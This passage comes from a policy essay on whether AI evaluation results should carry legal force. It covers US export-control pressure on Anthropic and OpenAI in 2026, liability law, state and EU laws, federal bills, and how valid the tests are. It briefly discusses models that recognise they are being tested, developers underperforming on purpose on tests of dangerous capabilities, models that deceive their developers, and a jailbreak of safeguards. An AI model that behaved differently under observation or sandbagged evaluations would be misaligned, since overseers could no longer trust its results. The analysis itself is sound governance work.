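If companies prefer to publicise their restraint, public cases would overstate how often developers act on bad results. Suppose that in a hypothetical year developers see 40 seriously bad results, act on 10 and ignore 30. If 80% of the results they acted on become public, and 10% of those they ignored, outsiders hear about eight of the first kind and three of the second. They would conclude that developers act on bad results 73% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

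Public evidence can also understate how often developers act on results. Developers probably fix many problems during training without telling anyone, and some abandon models that the public never hears about. The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra when a newspaper reported its cancellation, which OpenAI later confirmed. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model that it called only "Model 2". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several possible reasons for holding the model back, some to do with safety and some not, so outsiders cannot tell whether to count it as a case of restraint.

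The public cases show that developers sometimes act on bad results without a legal duty to do so, even to their own disadvantage, but they don't show how often this happens. There is no public case of a developer holding back a profitable model because of the danger to strangers when a rival had an equally strong model and the developer had no substitute to sell. Supporters of binding rules care most about that situation, and the revisions to the companies' frameworks suggest that a developer in it would probably release the model.

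Employees are the people most likely to reveal that a developer ignored a result, so the dismissals at OpenAI worry evaluators, whatever the truth about them. A better remedy would be to require developers to report every result above a stated threshold and what they decided to do about it. Researchers would then have the 27 missing cases in the example as well as the three that leaked.

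## Government pressure and lawsuits without a testing law: the United States in 2026

A government alarmed by a bad test result may put pressure on a developer even if no law requires the developer to act on that result. In May 2026, while the White House was still considering a review of new models, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model "without consequence" would not be meaningful oversight. Within two months the government had forced one company's best models off the market and persuaded another to delay a general release, although Congress had passed no law on testing. Officials relied on an old power over exports and on developers' knowledge that the government might use it again.

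### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would designate models above a certain threshold on the tests "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model met that definition, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. Trump had rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days because he thought it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

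The order does not create a duty to test or to act. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that it would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days were too short to find the risks.

It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance. This means only that the section itself creates no such power, which is weaker than a ban on licensing. Another clause preserves each agency's existing legal authority, so any agency that could already restrict a model still could. The Commerce Department used its existing authority to restrict a model ten days later.

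### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including filters that block requests related to hacking.

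On the afternoon of 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national, including its own employees, from using either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter if the company disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

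The legal basis was export control, under which a company may need a licence to send sensitive technology abroad. Officials can tell a single company that it needs one by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns technology that may reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act, lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick gave the military-intelligence risk as his reason.

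The essay doubts that the law reaches that far. Giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology counts as an export only if somebody "releases" the technology, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release. People who use Fable 5 receive answers to their questions but don't see the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, but the regulations already exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) accepted that the reported hacking skills gave the government some factual basis for its fear, but called a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world "without precedent". On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn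 the order.

The role of test results is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to point out several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics and that officials described the evidence to it only verbally.

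Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

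Anthropic tried to get the same exploit from eight other models, and all of them could produce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that finding holds, the Amazon result could not distinguish a dangerous model from an ordinary one. The company added that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible today, so a government that applied this standard to everyone would halt nearly every new release. The earlier example of a test that flags 90% of safe models showed why a rule based on such a test can do more harm than no rule.

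The government's fear was still reasonable in one respect, because Fable 5's safeguards were the only thing preventing the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. A flaw in them therefore mattered more than the same flaw in a weaker model's safeguards. The administration also said that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

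The controls ended after two and a half weeks of negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports his explanation that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their tests.

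CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's testing therefore seems unlikely to have caused the order, but it may well have helped officials end it.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while its rival's models were unavailable. Two White House offices asked it to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that the administration wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

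OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from network defenders and other users. In the company's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and assembled parts of an attack, but did not produce a complete working one. This put it below the "Cyber Critical" level in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

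*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, as part of the approval process, OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and received feedback on them. Meanwhile, CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The general release came on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a collaborative exchange with the administration. He did not list them there, so outsiders cannot judge how much the extra fortnight improved the model.

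| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Means | Export-control order, with penalties | Request |
| Stated concern | Foreign military intelligence could get the models | Hacking ability close to that of Mythos |
| Evidence behind it | Amazon's report; the government also cites its own evaluation | A preview of the model's abilities |
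| CAISI's known part | Tested the old and new safeguards | Tested the model before general release |
| How long the public waited | 19 days without Fable 5 | 13 days between the preview and general release |

### Whether "voluntary" was accurate

When reporters wrote that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies. This was legally correct. No statute obliged OpenAI to wait, and the company could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking the June order.

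But OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic's best models off the market with a single letter. According to S&P Global, Kessler later told Congress that companies were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model whose developer bypasses the order's process. That comes close to saying that developers can be penalized for leaving the voluntary process.

A developer that refused might have received its own export-control letter and lost weeks of sales while rivals released new models. It might also have lost the government as a customer. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models in domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional, but Anthropic had to go to court to get that ruling.

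To see how a threat like this works, suppose a two-week delay costs a developer 1 unit of profit and a forced withdrawal costs 8. Refusing to wait then makes sense only if the chance of a withdrawal is below one in eight. After 12 June, few executives would have put the chance that low for a model that officials had already compared with Mythos.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the result as a soft compliance system, in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). Quartz (2026) noted that a government-approved customer list went beyond the June order, which relied on voluntary participation.

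OpenAI probably had motives besides fear. It had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and it hoped that cooperating would lead to a predictable process for later models. Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive". So OpenAI's consent was real, but the official body it dealt with could have seriously harmed it for refusing.

The ControlAI adviser claimed that nobody had ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model before deployment because of an external evaluation. GPT-5.6 is the closest to a counterexample, because CAISI tested the model while the general release waited, and the company changed the model before releasing it. But officials asked for the limit because of what they had seen in a preview, before CAISI's additional testing. The delay made time for the tests, and no bad result from CAISI is known to have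 caused it. The Fable case is a weaker counterexample, because the model was already on sale and the finding came from a company that works with Anthropic on security.

The adviser can therefore still argue that no evaluator has stopped a release by producing a bad result. But the claim that external testing can delay a release only under a testing law is no longer plausible.

The pressure rested on export control law, which Congress did not write with test results in mind, and this limits what the pressure can achieve. Export controls apply to foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, and a developer that verified citizenship could have kept selling to Americans. The law is also much easier to apply to some dangers than to others. Officials can connect hacking ability with foreign spies, but they would struggle to do the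 same for a finding that a model deceives its own developer. METR's October criticism of Anthropic's monitoring led to no comparable order.

### What the missing rules cost

Officials did not have to satisfy any published standard, which let them act quickly but made their decisions hard to predict or challenge. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a dozen questions (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the Fable order, whether other public models had the same ability, whether anybody had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. A company that wanted to avoid a similar order would need most of these answers.

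Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who once advised the administration on AI, complained that it had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. The June order does not help a developer that wants to object, because it expressly creates no right enforceable against the government. Even Anthropic says that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants them to do so through a transparent statutory process that would also bind its competitors.

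In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the government had also told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role and the effort to secure critical infrastructure, but he wanted CAISI to continue its work alongside them and to publish where possible. For example, he said businesses could use CAISI's research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to avoid unsafe products.

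The loss matters because publication is the main way a test helps people other than the developer. British phone companies heard about Claude Mythos Preview because UK AISI published its evaluation and Ofcom passed it on. A classified American result might reach the agencies that need it most, but a small bank or a rural hospital would learn of it only if somebody in government decided to tell them. The June order creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can share software weaknesses and fixes, which could make up for part of the loss.

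The framework that the order called for is also secret. In early August the White House said it was finished but refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Representatives of more than ten American companies went to the White House on 4 August to read it. The framework exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett 2026). By 10 September the White House had still not published it (CBS News 2026).

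By then, a coalition of left and right had asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview and argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. A start-up about to train its first frontier model cannot plan for a threshold it has not seen.

In September, the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished with them. The American and British governments had both tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If officials can make one of two competent testers wait just by asking, informal pressure can reduce testing as easily as it can increase it.

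The administration has reasons for preferring this arrangement. It says that burdensome regulation would stifle the innovation on which American leadership depends, and a private letter takes days while a new regulation can take years. When a Republican congressman asked Kessler whether Congress should look harder at his bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The obvious reason to classify tests of hacking ability is that published ones would help developers train for them and might teach attackers something. That justifies keeping the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold secret, but not which official decides, how long a review may last, or how a company can contest the outcome.

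Informal arrangements sometimes turn into firmer ones. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how this happened to a voluntary cybersecurity framework that NIST published in 2014. Three years later, the government required its own agencies to use the framework or face budget consequences, and it spread to private companies through federal contracts. But the consumer privacy principles that the Obama administration announced in 2012 never became law, because the government had no similar leverage over the companies it wanted to change. Liu thinks AI resembles the cybersecurity case because developers want federal contracts.

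### Test results as evidence in court

General law also gives test results some force, without an official having to decide anything in advance. Under American negligence law, an injured person can recover damages from a company that failed to take reasonable care against a risk it should have foreseen. Companies often reply that nobody could have foreseen the risk, but a dated evaluation describing it makes that defence very hard to sustain. The injured person's lawyers can usually obtain the evaluation, because each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant records. If the company knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway, many states also allow a jury to award punitive damages. Test results can also matter under consumer-protection law, where a company that advertises its model as safe while its own tests suggest otherwise risks a finding that it deceived its customers.

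After the June order, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that both joining and staying out of voluntary government schemes carry legal risks. Voluntary frameworks that most of an industry joins tend to become standards of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a sensible company. A developer that stays out of the government's optional testing scheme could therefore look careless to a jury. But a company that shares data on its weaknesses with the government's clearinghouse may later have that data subpoenaed. According to Liu, Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah have tried to ease worries about liability in cybersecurity by giving organisations a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security follows recognised standards.

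Liability that depends on what a company knew can have the same effect as a ban. In the example of the thousand models, a developer would hold back a flagged model if it bore a fifth of the harm instead of a tenth. Courts could produce the same result by imposing the larger share only when the developer's own records showed that the model had been flagged.

However, the developer would do even better by not testing at all, which brings it 8.8 per model instead of 8.48. Courts can remove this incentive by treating a failure to test as careless in itself. If the developer also bears a fifth of the harm when it skips a test that a careful company would have run, releasing an untested model brings it only 8.0, so it will test.

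The arithmetic holds only if victims win their lawsuits. A hospital that loses its records to hackers may never learn which model they used, and even if it did, it would have to prove that the developer's carelessness led to the attack. Lawsuits can also take years, and the developer will have replaced the model several times by then. The risk of a lawsuit therefore deters developers less than a prompt and certain fine of the same amount would.

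Criminal prosecution is a more distant possibility. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The main federal computer crime law mostly punishes intentional or knowing access, so a company whose agent broke into a network on its own initiative would deny intending the break-in. That denial would be less convincing if earlier tests had shown the agent doing the same thing. Ropes & Gray advises companies that deploy agents to check whether a court could find that the agents' behaviour exceeds authorised access.

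California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission's demands to AI companies could show how much evaluations matter in practice. Evaluations would matter most if the state or the commission had to prove what a company knew before something went wrong. If the harm itself or the company's advertising is enough to establish a violation, a case can succeed without evaluations.

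## What attaching legal consequences does to the tests

Courts and export officials can give a test result legal force that its designers never planned for. A statute could do this more predictably by specifying in advance which results matter and what they require. Some people who eventually want such a statute think passing it too soon would make the tests less useful. Developers might train their models to score well, stop showing unfinished models to outsiders, or fight in court over measurements that nobody yet knows how to make well. The danger depends on how much legal consequence a law attaches to a result, and so far legislators have attached very little.

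### What the laws in force require

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of frontier models. Only 22% of the provisions were binding law. Only the EU required developers to evaluate their models, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Bans on particular uses of AI were nearly four times as common as bans on what a system can do, so regulators mostly have to wait for somebody to cause harm.

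The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and must assess and reduce the risks. But the Act specifies no test result at which they must stop. Companies can show that they comply by signing the code of practice, which commits them to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and to proceed with a model only if it meets them. The AI Office can request a recall, but only after an official decides that the case is serious enough.

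Researchers disagree about how far these rules reach beyond Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe the argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full paperwork only for European customers. Others reply that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and that building a different model for each market would cost too much, so signatories will follow the code worldwide.

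California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each company must publish a framework explaining what thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk, and how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

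SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promises in that framework not to release a model that crosses a certain threshold, the law requires it to keep the promise. The law does not itself define a dangerous result or forbid the release of a dangerous model, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch".

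The company can escape that duty by rewriting the framework, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also doesn't have to promise anything so specific, and the penalty gives its lawyers a reason to advise against doing so. Anthropic's compliance framework, which Nathan Calvin called weaker than its voluntary scaling policy, may be an example. The penalty is also small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with these duties.

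New York came closer to a real duty to act. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to describe how they would test whether a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and the ban on release was dropped in the negotiations.

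Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection had merit, because evaluators have not agreed on which test results show that a risk is unreasonable. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules. It drops the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

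Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, with the California and New York laws. All three rely on published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

None of the three laws contains a number that a tester could compare with a score. Their exact numbers measure the size of a company, the computing power used to train a model or the scale of a disaster. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

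### Two proposals for a federal law

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The June draft of the bill relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto (IAPP, *A view from DC*). The July version gives the Commerce Department something close to a veto.

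According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verifier. The department would license the verifiers, who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

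Verifiers would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is the same calculation as in the example of the thousand models, but done on behalf of everyone, not just the developer. A flagged model in that example would fail.

The *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also require the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The department would also revoke a licence when new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

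Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and that developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

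Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators would certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm to the developer and its users. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Apollo Research had a similar fear in 2023.

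The draft looks weaker than the framework Anthropic published in June, which asked Congress for mandatory independent tests and legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic still says the bill represents the framework. After the criticism, it promised to revise the wording that would override state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

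Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, because a private letter in June led to the loss of its two best models. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same worry by making its emergency orders the only way federal officials can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. That might not have helped Anthropic, since the stated reason for the June order was the risk from foreign military intelligence.

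| Instrument | Duty to test | Duty to act on a result | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, to reduce risks, but no stated result | AI Office can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes, for signatories | Yes, under the signatory's own criteria | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Yes, by the developer's own methods | Only what the developer's framework promises | None |
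| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | None |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Much as in California, with audits from 2028 | Much as in California | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, with licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Verifier must refer an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Department, by emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft (proposal) | Yes, with self-certified evaluators | Evaluator must report an imminent risk | Federal court, at the department's request |

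None of the seven ties a specific test result, such as a score, to a specific action by the developer. The two 72-hour rules come closest, but they bind the evaluator, and they apply when the evaluator judges that a danger is imminent, which evaluators rarely do. METR's October verdict on Anthropic was that the evidence was weak but the risk was probably low. A verifier that reached the same verdict would have had nothing to refer. In any case, the FRONTIER Act was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

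A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Whether the tests are good enough to bind anyone

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study that found badly designed tasks in seven of ten popular tests of AI agents. In one documented case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Caban argues that such errors multiply. If a test loses 30% of its valid signal through badly chosen tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulated users and 25% through unreliable marking, it keeps only 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, of that signal. Caban offers this as a rough guide, not a proved result.

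Public tests also miss some of the worst dangers. Another study that Caban cites compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the abilities relevant to the EU's AI Act, and found that none tested for evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Evaluators such as METR have their own tests for some of these abilities, but a legislator can't simply copy a pass mark for them from a public benchmark.

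The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar objection to OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, arguing that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, depend on measurements that do not yet exist.

These weaknesses reduce the value of non-binding results too. A test that cannot distinguish dangerous models from safe ones is no more use to a phone company or a minister than to a court. So anyone who thinks the tests are too unreliable for a law cannot also claim that publishing the results informs the public well. But a minister, unlike a developer under a statutory duty, can discount a doubtful result. Caban therefore proposes a stricter standard for tests that decide whether a system may go on sale. Agreement between markers should reach 0.80 for these tests, against 0.67 for exploratory research, on a scale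 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance.

A binding rule can still do good with a mediocre test if dangerous models are common enough. In the example, where 4% of models are dangerous and the test catches 80% of them, holding every flagged model is better than having no rule unless the test wrongly flags more than two-thirds of safe models. If only one model in 200 is dangerous, that limit falls to about 8%, so at the example's false-alarm rate of 10%, having no rule would be better. Much of the disagreement about immature tests is therefore about how many models are dangerous.

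Legislators can partly avoid that quarrel by making a flag trigger a closer look instead of a ban. Bommasani and colleagues had this kind of threshold in mind when they advised California, and gave disclosure and third-party assessment as examples of what it might trigger. Suppose that each flagged model goes through a second, slower examination, which costs 1 unit including the delay. It fails 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's. The developer must hold only the models that fail both.

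| Rule | Net benefit per model if 4% are dangerous | Net benefit per model if 0.5% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None; developers release everything | 1.60 | 8.95 |
| Hold every flagged model | 7.04 | 8.76 |
| Examine flagged models again and hold those that fail | 7.14 | 9.47 |

The two-step rule does best in both columns, so people who disagree about the danger could all vote for it. Its advantage would shrink if the second examination reused the tasks of the first and so repeated its mistakes. It also needs skilled examiners who are available when a flag is raised.

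Waiting for better tests also has risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules and acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is one response, since it makes companies disclose evidence that legislators can use later.

### Making developers defend their tests

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) treat weak tests as a reason for stricter law. They argue that a developer who cites a test that found no danger as evidence that a model is safe should have to list the assumptions behind that claim and justify them to outside experts. For a model that already exists, the main assumptions are that the testers have thought of every way it could do harm, that a model that fails the test tasks could not do the real ones, and that the testers got the best performance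 out of it.

UK AISI's April test of Claude Mythos Preview shows how easily such assumptions fail. In the "Cooling Tower" simulation, the model got stuck in the office computers. That result would show that industrial plants are safe from it only if attackers always had to enter that way. In the other simulation, the token limit kept the testers from seeing the model's best performance.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse, because testers can study what criminals would try. They know of no way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might harm people in a way no human would think of. Predicting the danger of future models is harder still, since testers must assume that warning signs will appear early enough for somebody to stop.

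They want regulation that stops development if a test shows too high a probability of danger, or if the developer cannot justify its assumptions. They also mention "yellow lines", beyond which work could continue only with extreme caution. They believe many of the assumptions are impossible to justify today, so the strict version of their rule would probably halt work on the most capable models. Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous one expects those models to be.

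A legislature that did not want a halt could still adopt the duty to declare assumptions and publish the experts' verdict on them. This would fit easily into a law like SB 53, which already requires summaries of risk assessments. Experts might then catch flaws like those METR found in Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

### Training for the test

A legal pass mark gives developers a reason to prepare their models for one particular test. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a question's power to tell AI systems apart as φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of frontier models, and φ is a function that peaks when the two are equal. The variable z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, because it has leaked into training data or because developers have tuned their models to the test. A question with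 a z of 0.5 is half as informative as a fresh one of the same difficulty, and a fully leaked question provides no information.

Tests can become less informative even without any law. Esposito and Zhang cite documented cases of leaked test questions affecting GPT-4 and Llama 2, and note that AI models surpassed people on SuperGLUE, a language test, within 18 months. Customers and investors already give developers an incentive to score well, and a legal pass mark would add to it.

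But their model concerns tests on which developers want high scores. If the law restricted models with dangerous abilities, a developer would want its model to do badly. It could get a low score without cheating, by trying less hard to draw out the model's abilities. A law against releasing any model that can take over a simulated network would therefore achieve little unless it also set how many tokens and attempts the testers must allow. Having someone other than the developer run the test would also be safer. Models can sometimes recognise a test, so good behaviour during it is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

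Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions in use secret, because they become less useful once they are published, but publishing the procedures for writing and marking them so that outsiders can judge whether the test is sound. The US government has followed only half of this advice, since it keeps secret both its hacking tests and its framework for using them. Esposito and Zhang also expect private companies to invest too little in good tests, because most of the benefits go to other people, so they recommend sustained public funding. Binding rules would need more evaluation capacity, since someone has to keep replacing the questions.

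A regulator could also keep a separate test that carries no consequences, like the national exam that Hanushek and Raymond used to study American schools. If models looked steadily safer on the official test but no safer on the separate one, the regulator would have good reason to suspect that developers were tuning them to the official test.

### What developers might stop sharing

UK AISI's supporters worry that a testing body with enforcement powers would lose the trust of the companies it tests. A developer that lends testers an unfinished model with its safeguards removed risks little if they can only give advice. It risks much more if the results can stop the release, and it may then hand over the model later or provide only what the law requires.

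The events of 2026 give this worry little support. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic promised the US government more help with testing. UK AISI, which had no power to impose consequences, lost its early access, though at the White House's request. One company under pressure from its own government is weak evidence, but voluntary access has clearly not been secure.

A law can also make access compulsory, as the EU has done and the FRONTIER Act would do, and it can remove some reasons for refusing. Under SB 53, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so it does not trigger a transparency report. SB 53's list of reportable incidents also excludes cases where a model deceived its developer only in a test designed to provoke deception, so a company can test hard for deception without creating a legal problem for itself.

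Legal compulsion is less effective at getting companies to help. Quick exchanges like the one that led OpenAI to fix ChatGPT Agent might become harder if every message could be used as evidence in an enforcement case. One answer is to keep testers separate from enforcers, as in the American nuclear industry, whose private institute rarely had to turn to the regulator. UK AISI could work similarly if Parliament gave another body the power to block releases and required AISI to refer only its most serious findings to that body.

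Another answer is to protect people who report problems. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who have reasonable cause to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to staff who use it.

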